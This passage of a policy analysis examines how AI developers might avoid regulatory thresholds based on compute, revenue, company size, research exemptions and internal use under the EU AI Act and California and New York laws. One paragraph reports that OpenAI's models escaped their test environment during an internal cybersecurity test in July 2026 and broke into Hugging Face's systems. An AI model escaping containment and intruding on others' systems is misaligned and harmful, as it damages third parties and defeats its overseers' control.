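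On several points the guidelines are closer to industry's position than to the principles. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended leaving discarded branches out of the compute count, along with the recalculation of intermediate results that chips perform to save memory. The Commission also excludes this recalculation, as well as failed experiments. Its 30% margin follows the fourth principle. It follows the fifth only in part, because a developer must record its assumptions but has to describe its method to the Commission only when it notifies, and developers that think they are below the threshold don't notify.

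The Commission requires a provider to include other people's open weights in its total, which is stricter than what Casper and colleagues propose, but it is looser about the developer's own open resources. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. This would remove the advantage the hypothetical company could get from publishing its synthetic data, and would stop a developer from releasing a half-trained model and then leaving it out of the total as a public resource.

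Their definition of a developer includes separate legal entities in a formal partnership, so it covers the two firms that split a run by contract. None of the principles would catch a developer that concealed a run, and Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that spreading the work over many sites could make concealment easier.

The strict approach burdens honest developers. Large laboratories run thousands of experiments that feed into several models, so assigning each experiment to one project is partly arbitrary. Casper and colleagues concede that some grey areas will remain and rely on the itemised reports to expose them. To read those reports, a regulator would need accountants who understand machine learning, and few do.

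### Looking for a cluster below the lines

If developers were keeping training compute below 10^25 FLOP, there should be a surplus of models just below that threshold and a gap just above it. The best public data is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025. It has 33 entries from 12 developers, and 25 of the entries include a numerical compute estimate.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
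|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Over 1.2 and under 2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2 to under 3 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |
| No estimate, but probably above 10^25 | 8 |

Models on the list are most densely concentrated just above the threshold, where bunching would leave a gap. But developers had at least begun training all of them before the duties took effect in August 2025, and some before the EU had settled on the threshold. The list therefore mostly shows how developers behaved when crossing the threshold had no regulatory consequences.

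Two of the six models nearest the 10^25-operation threshold may not be over it. Inflection reported that training Inflection-2 took 10^25 operations, exactly the threshold. The company said its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 operations based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 performed better than Inflection-2 and had probably taken at least as much compute. That assumption is sensible, but without it Inflection-2.5 would fall below the threshold.

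Many of the other figures are rougher. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers a language model's compute from its scores on standard tests. On models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but its test scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. A model whose developer stopped at 0.96 × 10^25 could easily appear in the data at twice or half that figure, so errors of this size would hide a gap extending 25% above the threshold.

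There is even less evidence about models below the threshold. Epoch lists 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 but can't rule out being over it. Any model deliberately kept under the threshold would probably be on this list, along with models whose developers had smaller budgets. Epoch was searching for models above the threshold, so it had no reason to record those below it as carefully.

Even exact compute figures would be weak evidence of whether developers avoid the range just above 10^25, because there are so few models. If the 23 models between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two would fall between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25. Even if developers were not avoiding that range, it would be empty by chance about one time in ten. It would take about 30 exactly measured models between 10^25 and 10^26 for an empty range to be statistically significant at the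 usual 5% level.

Epoch AI's data show only two models above 10^26. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the executive order with its 10^26 reporting rule had ended. The timing is weak evidence that the rule affected the release, because training at that scale takes months and xAI must have done much of the work while the order was in force. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch gives a speculative range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

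Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, with about 6.4 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the American threshold of 10^26. Cost and the available chips are more likely than regulation to explain why both models stayed below it. OpenAI released them before California enacted SB 53, and a company that wanted the most capable exempt model would have reason to train much closer to the threshold.

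Nobody appears to have published a reliable 2026 count of models above 10^25. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported 12 in April and more than 30 in May, and attributed the second figure to Epoch. Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 12 developers, and the number of models on it is consistent with "more than 30", so the website may have confused the two counts and presented an old list as a doubling. It also reports that training compute grows about 44-fold a year, while Epoch's figure for frontier language models is about fivefold.

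The true number must be well above 33 by now. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, and Epoch projected in 2025 that about 30 models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. By then there may be enough models to look for a gap, but only if developers disclose their compute, which those with something to hide have the least reason to do.

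The data rule out a widespread move by developers to stay below 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted that threshold. Public evidence doesn't show whether one or two developers have stayed just below it since the duties took effect.

### Would developers use less compute anyway?

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in 2024 that compute is an odd thing to attach a threshold to. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares it with size limits on banks. Banks want to grow, so a size limit at least works against what they would otherwise do. Compute is a cost that companies already try to cut, and a threshold gives them one more reason to cut it.

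Ball cites several efficiency gains. A year after GPT-4's release, the Canadian developer Cohere released a model that outperformed the original version with about an eighteenth of the parameters. The Japanese company Sakana AI used very little new compute to merge existing open models into one that outperformed each of them. Ball also mentions a rumour that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it offered customers by 80% to 90%. He concludes that a fixed threshold will cover much of the industry as compute gets cheaper, and that one governments keep raising will apply only to the largest companies, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities soon afterwards.

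His argument implies that avoidance is hard to prove. A developer that lands below 10^25 with a good model will say it found a way to train with less compute, and this will usually be true. The threshold may have influenced which efficiency projects it funded, but outsiders couldn't see that.

The weak point in this argument is that a company that learns to train the same model with half the compute can spend the same amount on a better model instead of saving the money. Frontier developers have consistently chosen the better model, and their training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year despite the efficiency gains that Ball describes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's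 threefold. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth in training, but neither company appears to be trying to stay small.

Ball acknowledges that frontier developers want massive scale, and his argument fits other companies better. A start-up that sells a model for summarising legal documents needs only a certain level of quality, so each efficiency gain lowers the compute it uses. Chinese developers short of advanced chips are in a similar position. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, under export controls that limited which chips it could buy.

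A developer that limits compute to save money can end up anywhere below 10^25, but one that limits it because of the AI Act has no reason to go much below that threshold. V3 is too far below it for the Act to explain the gap. The Act would be a more plausible explanation for a model at 0.97 × 10^25 from a company that could plainly have afforded twice as much compute, although the company's own 30% margin of error would still leave room for doubt.

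## Exemptions based on company size

A start-up can train a very large model while having few staff or low sales. The EU, California and New York all exempt small companies from some duties, but they differ in how they measure size and which duties they lift. A company's size usually changes slowly, but its owners can quickly change which other companies count as part of it, for instance by selling some of their shares. How well a size limit works therefore depends on its rules on connected companies.

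### Small firms and small mid-caps in the EU

The EU takes its size limits from two general Commission recommendations. A small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is above that size but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

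A firm has to meet only one of the two financial limits, which favours AI laboratories. A laboratory with 200 staff, €2 billion in the bank and a turnover of €10 million still counts as a small or medium-sized firm because its turnover is low, even though its balance sheet is more than forty times the limit.

The laboratory gains little from this, because the AI Act's relief for smaller firms mostly concerns high-risk systems. According to ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, legislators did not grant a request for relief from the duties on general-purpose models. The laboratory therefore has the same duties for its models as Google. The lower caps on fines for smaller firms don't apply to breaches of those duties either.

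The firms that stand to gain make products such as CV-sorting or credit-scoring tools. The bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept simplified technical files from these firms, but the European Parliament and Council kept the list of subjects a file has to cover, so a small firm covers the same subjects more briefly. Its quality-management procedures may be in proportion to its size if they are still rigorous enough to meet the Act's requirements. Smaller firms also get priority in the supervised test environment that the AI Office may set up. Firms of every size must manage risks, check data, provide for human oversight and report incidents.

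The maximum fine for a prohibited practice can jump when a firm reaches 250 staff. For a small or medium-sized firm that breaks the rules on AI systems, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. In 2026 small mid-caps got the same protection for most breaches, but not for prohibited practices. A firm with 249 staff and a turnover of €45 million therefore risks at most €3.15 million for a prohibited practice, and €35 million once it becomes a small mid-cap. This difference matters only to dishonest firms, such as the maker of an app that creates nude images of real people without their consent, a practice the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. Few such firms are likely to need 250 staff.

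### The $500 million test in California and New York

California's and New York's frontier AI laws cover a developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Covered developers have more duties if they are "large frontier developers." The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, both define these as developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

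| Duty | $500 million or less | Above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Short public report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety framework, with a yearly review | No | Yes |
| Published summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | No | Yes |
| Regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes |
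| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs (New York) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaching these duties | None specified | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

The short report lists the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts that most developers publish anyway. The penalties in the last row matter more. New York's attorney general can seek penalties under the act only from large frontier developers, and California's penalty clause has the same limit. A developer with revenue of $499 million therefore has light duties and no specified fine for ignoring them.

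The revenue test misses developers that have plenty of money but few sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would not need a safety framework in either state. New York's original act would have required more of these developers because, according to JD Supra, that version applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, whatever its sales.

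California's legislators acknowledged in their bill that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation. The bill also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so that the "large" category covers "well-resourced" developers. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer belongs in the category. Revenue is a poor measure of resources because a laboratory can be rich without sales, and it is hard for outsiders to verify because private companies seldom publish their accounts.

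### Rules for smaller employers

Some state rules apply to ordinary businesses that use AI to decide whom to hire, house or lend to. California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and exempt businesses that fall below all three thresholds in the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The thresholds are about $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households, and half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. A restaurant chain with $20 million in sales that screens job applicants with AI and keeps few customer records would be exempt.

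A small subsidiary of a larger business may not be exempt. California's privacy law treats a company as part of the business that controls it if the two share a brand and the business shares customers' data with it. A group could therefore keep a small subsidiary outside the rules by giving it a different name and not sharing customer data with it.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have spared many businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some duties, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it this year before it took effect. Unlike California's rules, the new law covers organisations of any size, including non-profits. An employer that hires in both states therefore gains less by staying under California's limits, because it still has to tell applicants in Colorado about its AI tools and explain adverse decisions.

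A business slightly above California's revenue limit can also avoid the rules more easily by adding human review than by shrinking. The rules cover only tools that make a decision without human involvement, so they don't apply if someone who understands the output and has the authority to change the decision reviews each result. This review gives applicants some of the protection the rules were meant to provide.

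### Who counts as part of the company

Suppose a model company has 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million, and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A technology group with 50,000 staff and a turnover of €20 billion owns 60% of the company, and the founders own the rest.

The EU distinguishes linked enterprises from partner enterprises. Two companies are linked if one controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes, and each then counts all of the other's staff and turnover. They are partners if one holds at least 25% of the other without controlling it, and each then counts a share of the other's staff and turnover in proportion to the stake. A holding below 25% normally doesn't count. California and New York have no partner category. They count all the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls,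 or that have the same controlling owner.

| Investor's stake | Staff under EU rules | EU category | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group, 60% | 50,200 | Large | Affiliate; above $500 million |
| Technology group, 30% | 15,200 | Large | Below $500 million, unless the group has control |
| Technology group, 20% | 200 | Small or medium-sized | Below $500 million, unless the group has control |
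| Company with 1,000 staff and €100 million turnover, 30% | 500 | Small mid-cap | Below $500 million, unless the investor has control |

If an investor owns 20% of the company, the company gets every relief in both the EU and the United States. The rules differ most when the technology group's stake is between 25% and 50%. The company then loses its EU reliefs, but the stake may make no difference in the United States.

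These percentages don't always decide whether companies are counted together. If a 20% investor can appoint most of the board, the EU treats the companies as linked. California's bill does not define control, so a court would have to decide whether a large minority stake combined with veto rights and an exclusive cloud contract qualifies. The EU also lets some investors, such as venture capital funds and universities, hold up to half of a company without counting as its partner, as long as they don't control it.

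A lawyer might still argue that the 60% subsidiary is a small firm, but the argument would probably fail. The AI Act's definition refers only to the article of the EU recommendation that sets the size limits, and the rules on connected companies are in the next article. The Act mentions partner and linked enterprises only when it lets small firms simplify parts of their quality management, which could suggest that they don't matter elsewhere. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital that the definition should match the one in the recommendation's whole annex. The separate mention also has its own effect, because it denies that relief even to firms that are still small after counting their partners.

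A different test decides who supervises a product. The AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or two companies in the same "undertaking", developed both the system and the model. In EU competition law, an undertaking is a whole economic unit, however many legal entities it contains. Moving a chatbot into a sister company would therefore leave it under the AI Office, whereas an unrelated firm that builds a chatbot on the same model would usually be supervised by a national authority.

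### Which moves make sense

The easiest way to preserve a start-up's size-based exemptions is to limit an investment to a minority stake. A group that wants access to the start-up's technology may be almost as happy with 24% as with 30%, and at 24% the start-up keeps its EU reliefs. In the United States, the group can hold a larger stake as long as it doesn't gain control. Investors already prefer minority stakes for other reasons, such as avoiding a merger review, so a 24% holding would be weak evidence that the AI Act influenced the deal.

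A spin-off works only if the group gives up control, because affiliates' revenue is counted together. A group that trained a frontier model before the spin-off also remains a frontier developer, since the American definitions cover anyone who "has trained" such a model. New York's registration rules would reveal some of these changes. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, and to file again when a model changes owner. But a developer that considers itself below $500 million in revenue doesn't file, so the state gets no ownership records from the companies most likely to have miscounted their affiliates.

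Licensing a finished model to a smaller firm doesn't exempt the large developer from its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the smaller firm has no duties. But letting another company use the model counts as deploying it, so the large developer must publish its report and risk summaries by the time the smaller firm gets access.

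An unfinished model is a harder case because giving a model to someone mainly for development doesn't count as deploying it. A large developer could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and give it to a small independent company, which trains it with another 2 × 10^25 and sells the result. On one reading of California's bill, the first company hasn't deployed the model and the second hasn't used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so neither has to publish a report. The state could reply that the second company's total includes the original run. New York's definition of a developer includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so officials there could treat the two companies as one. The large developer would gain little anyway, since it would still need a safety framework and would have given another firm control of its model.

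Developers can delay revenue more easily than they can reduce it. A developer that can postpone a tenth of its annual revenue until January by signing contracts later would stay exempt for another year if its total would otherwise have been between $500 million and about $555 million. If its revenue triples every year, it has about a one in ten chance of ending a year in that range. Turning customers away makes less sense. If the extra duties cost $10 million a year and the developer earns 50 cents of profit per dollar of sales, it would turn away at most $20 million of sales to stay exempt.

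Every growing developer also gets a delay without having to change its plans. A company that passes $500 million in March has no extra duties until the following January, so it can release a model that December without publishing risk assessments.

Underreporting revenue to qualify for an exemption does not suit a company that is raising billions. Its investors value it partly on its revenue, so it wants to show them the highest figure it can defend. Giving the state a much lower figure would invite a fraud investigation. French employers could report different headcounts to two agencies because nobody compared them, whereas lawyers and accountants examine a large developer's sales before every funding round.

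### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in 2024, has since proposed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that the law should cover large developers as organisations. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they also suggest counting only compute spending.

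Regulating developers by their total spending removes several ways around a model threshold. A developer with ten models just under 10^25 FLOP gets no exemption for any of them. Small models that perform well by reasoning for longer, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, are covered too. The developer can't avoid a disclosure by calling a new model an update, since it would report regularly on everything it trains or runs. The law could also cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

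Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that a developer could divide its research spending among several companies. They reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to look past such splits, including tests in labour and banking law that treat companies under common control as one. They also expect any attempt to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. This is convincing, since a regulator with ten companies to watch could read each one's accounts, whereas Japan's tax office had thousands to watch when S-Line split its trucking business.

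They cite no AI developer that has tried it. Developers have had little time to try it under the state laws, since California's test is less than a year old and New York's does not apply yet. Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the closest case, but the dispute there was over merger review.

Relabelling is a bigger weakness than splitting. The sample clause covers work aimed at a broadly capable model, so a company could record some of that work as ordinary product engineering, much as Chinese manufacturers recorded office expenses as research. This could keep a company that spends $1.1 billion below the threshold, but one that spends $5 billion would have to mislabel four-fifths of its research.

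The proposal can also miss dangerous models from smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. Unlike a revenue test, a spending test will eventually cover a well-funded laboratory without customers, but when it does depends on the threshold. A laboratory that spends $600 million a year would be below the proposal's sample threshold but far above the $100 million in New York's original act.

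*Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) argues that the special challenges of foundation models come from the models, whoever makes them, and that compute thresholds are currently preferable to developer-level ones. Arnold and Bernardo, both of the Institute for Law & AI, sent the comments to California's expert working group in a personal capacity. They argue that compute tracks capability fairly well, and that developers usually know whether they are covered because their compute totals tend to be far above or below the threshold. They also consider compute thresholds hard to circumvent, although they accept that distillation is a problem and want regulators to update the thresholds often and add capability tests.

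The claim about circumvention holds for a developer at ten times the model threshold but is weaker for one within 30% of it, which may be able to choose a lower estimate in good faith. A spending test has the same weakness near its limit, but a company has only one total a year to keep down, whereas a model threshold gives it a new chance to stay under with every model.

California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold in a way that makes avoidance easier. The full duties apply only to developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, so a developer can escape them by staying below either figure, much as Nvidia escaped export controls with the A800. If exceeding either figure were enough, the laws would cover a rich laboratory without sales. But they would also cover any large company that trains a modest model and any small company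 that trains a big one, and California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms.

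## Research, internal use and self-declared low risk

A company whose revenue and compute are too high for the exemptions described so far still decides when and where it releases a model, and how it describes the work before release. Several exemptions in the EU's AI Act depend on those decisions. These exemptions have no numerical threshold, so an official who doubts a claim has to determine what the model is for, which the company usually knows better than anyone else.

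### Research before and after publication

The Act has two main research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that someone develops and puts into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, which can be the developer's own. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model, including commercial ones, but only until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a vendor that tests an unfinished CV-sorting tool on real applicants needs an approved testing plan or a place in a supervised test environment.

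Article 2(6) doesn't specify who must do the research, so lawyers disagree about whether a company can use it. The EU's data-protection law has a similar provision, and one of its recitals counts privately funded research as scientific. Pistillo (2025) prefers a comparison with the EU's chemicals law in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The chemicals law separates laboratory work, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at products, such as scaling up a process in a pilot plant. By analogy, a company would be doing science if it trained a small model to test a theory of learning, but not if it trained a full-size model to improve its next product.

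The comparison fits the Act's recitals, which also separate scientific from product-oriented research, but the Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. A company could call a large training run an experiment, and an official would have to judge its purpose from internal plans. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to put work in a research unit knowing that its data or models may later end up in products. The research label adds little while the work is unfinished, because Article 2(8) already covers it. It helps more with a finished model that the firm's own staff use, because Article 2(8) no longer applies and Article 2(6) might.

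Universities may lose the AI Act's research exemption when they publish their models. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that Article 2(6) protects only putting a model into service, and that uploading it to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face can count as placing it on the market, even for free. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models so that others can check the results. A group that does so could have the same risk-management and record-keeping duties as a commercial vendor if its system has a use on the Act's high-risk list.

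The main objection to this argument is that the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't normally count. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also binds public authorities and protects fundamental rights, so a narrow reading of "commercial" would defeat much of its purpose. The objection seems stronger for a university group that publishes one model with one paper than for a company's research unit that publishes every month, because the guide's criteria include how regularly someone supplies products and with what intentions. Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement, but they expect university lawyers to be cautious anyway.

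Their advice to researchers shows how an honest group might reshape a release. It could state that the model is intended only for research and publish the weights without an online demonstration, because the high-risk duties apply to systems and a demonstration can turn a model into one. For a general-purpose model, however, a research-only licence would help show a scientific purpose but forfeit the open-source exemption, which requires that everyone be free to use the model. If many researchers drop their demonstrations or restrict their licences, the public will get less from their work, even if none of them set out to avoid regulation.

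### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a model without releasing it. The European Commission still treats the model as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, but a recital to the Act exempts other purely internal uses. An unreleased model would therefore probably be covered if it answers customers' emails or helps decide which European employees to promote. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers write the next model would be covered, because the next model is a product, but the company could say that its engineers would have managed without help.

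Pistillo argues in three steps that the Act covers most internal use anyway. A developer that gives its staff an AI system for their own use in the EU puts that system into service. Under the same recital, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Companies nearly always use their internal models inside such systems, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. If he is right, the Act excludes only models still in development and those that meet the narrow test for scientific research. He adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's weak, specialised internal tools but not its most capable general-purpose model.

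The argument has gaps. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and this recital contains both the sentence Pistillo relies on and the exemption for purely internal processes. The words "in the Union" may matter more in practice, because a developer whose staff all work in California doesn't obviously put anything into service in the EU. The Act can still apply, however, if people in the EU use the system's output. Pistillo treats the question as open, and no court has ruled on it.

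The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's report that a research model it used only internally "had the broadest confirmed role". She concludes that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover a model just because they never released it. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. If a company had never released any of the models involved, its duty to report would depend on whether the Act covers internal use, which is disputed.

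Few developers would keep a model in-house permanently to avoid the Act, because they would give up all the revenue from selling it. Delaying the release costs less, and the developer can use the model in its own research in the meantime. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, before the Act existed, so a delay by itself is weak evidence of avoidance.

If a company plans to release the model, delaying the release doesn't suspend its duties, because the Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main pretraining run. Delay helps only a company that has no plan to put the model on the EU market, or can say that it hasn't decided. An official who doubted such a claim would need internal documents, much as the American judges used Ford's contract and brochures to establish what its vans were for. The Commission's new power to restrict a model's access to the market,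 which Stan reports, would have little effect on a developer that sells no access, though a fine would still hurt it.

This argument is weaker in California because SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. An American developer covered by SB 53 has to examine its unreleased models anyway, so it would gain less by keeping them outside the European rules.

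### Staying out of the EU market

Some companies have released AI products elsewhere and kept them from Europeans, at least for a while.

| Product | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened it in the EU in July 2023, two months after it reached about 180 other countries | Discussions with privacy regulators |
| Meta AI assistant | Paused the European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | The Irish privacy regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts |
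| Apple Intelligence | Brought it to European iPhones in March 2025, five months after American ones | Requirements in the Digital Markets Act to work with other companies' products |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched it in December 2024 without the EU and Britain, and added them in February 2025 | No particular law |
| Tencent's HunyuanVideo model | Released the weights in December 2024 under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea | None in the licence |

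None of these companies gave the AI Act as its reason; they usually cited privacy or competition law. All five decisions also came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act alone can't explain why OpenAI and Tencent also left out Britain, which has no equivalent law. Stability AI did mention the Act when it retired two old image generators, but it had already replaced them.

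Companies may also be arguing with regulators when they explain a delay. When Apple announced its delay in June 2024, it said the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken its users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as a sign that Apple's feature would restrict competition. Both may have believed what they said, but a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame that law for a delay, even if translation or a shortage of chips contributed.

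Four of the five products reached Europe within about nine months of the company launching them elsewhere or having to stop. This fits Slemrod's observation that people change the timing of a transaction more readily than the transaction itself. A company that delays can watch how regulators treat its competitors and spread out its compliance work, while losing only some early revenue.

Tencent's approach of excluding the EU in its licence costs even less. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market isn't the provider of its model there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. A developer that gives away its weights earns nothing from European downloads, so it can avoid the European duties this way and lose little. Europeans may well download the weights anyway, and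 the guidelines don't say how much a developer has to do to stop them.

The EU clause in Meta's Llama 4 licence probably doesn't free Meta from a provider's duties under the AI Act. It excludes European developers, but an American company can still build the model into an app and sell the app in Germany. For the exclusion to count, the Commission expects it to cover such products too.

A company might instead move only the training out of Europe. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether that law covers training elsewhere. Legislators tried to close this gap with a recital stating that developers should follow the policy wherever they train. A developer that relied on the gap would still have to write the policy if it sold its model in the EU, so it would save only on licensing its training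 data.

### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

The most valuable label for products built on models is probably "not high-risk". Article 6(3) lets a provider apply this label to its own system, even if the system has a use on the Act's sensitive list, on the grounds that it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the outcome of decisions.

To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a person has already done, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. A program that converts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but one that evaluates each applicant's likely performance would not, because the exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A vendor therefore has a reason to describe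 its ranking software as a tool that organises applications for the recruiter.

The provider itself decides whether a system is low risk, but must register the system and show the authorities its written reasons if they ask. The Commission proposed dropping the registration in November 2025, but the European Parliament and Council kept it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July 2026 amendments only reduced the information providers must submit. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the requirements, the provider faces a fine.

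Another tactic is to add a person who approves the system's output. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer and note that people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so the reviewer may pass on its errors. They cite an argument that American makers of medical software can similarly escape regulation by putting a health professional between the software and the patient.

The reviewer's influence depends on how much work the software saves. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 40. However carefully the recruiter chooses among those 40, the software has in practice rejected the other 360. If the recruiter read all 400 CVs before looking at the ranking, the software would have much less influence, but the employer would have little reason to buy it. A vendor that promises both large savings and no material influence on decisions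 is probably wrong about one of them.

### New York's hiring law

Article 6(3) has no track record yet because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. In New York City, employers have similarly decided for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them since the city began enforcing it in July 2023. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) summarises it, the law forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring decisions unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

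The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats screening and interviewing as one decision, and gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 60%, is therefore exempt, even if the score decides who gets an interview. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to report what they decide. Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

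For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, but it may also not use an automated hiring tool, or use one in a way the law doesn't cover. Investigators can't tell these cases apart from outside, which is what the study's title refers to.

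The compliance rate depends on a number that nobody has, the share of employers with a covered tool. The shares below are invented.

| Share of the 391 employers with a covered tool | Employers that should post an audit | Share of them that did |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 20% | about 78 | 23% |
| 60% | about 235 | 8% |

The same 18 audits could thus mean that almost every covered employer obeyed the law or that hardly any did. Even a low compliance rate would not show why employers posted no audit. Some may have avoided the law by adding a human reviewer or changing how they weighted the score to get outside the definition. Others may have ignored the law or never heard of it.

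Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. An impact ratio is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group the tool favours most, and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them and to publish nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the high ratios. An employer that stopped using a biased tool after seeing its audit would also be missing from the figures, and in that case the law would have worked.

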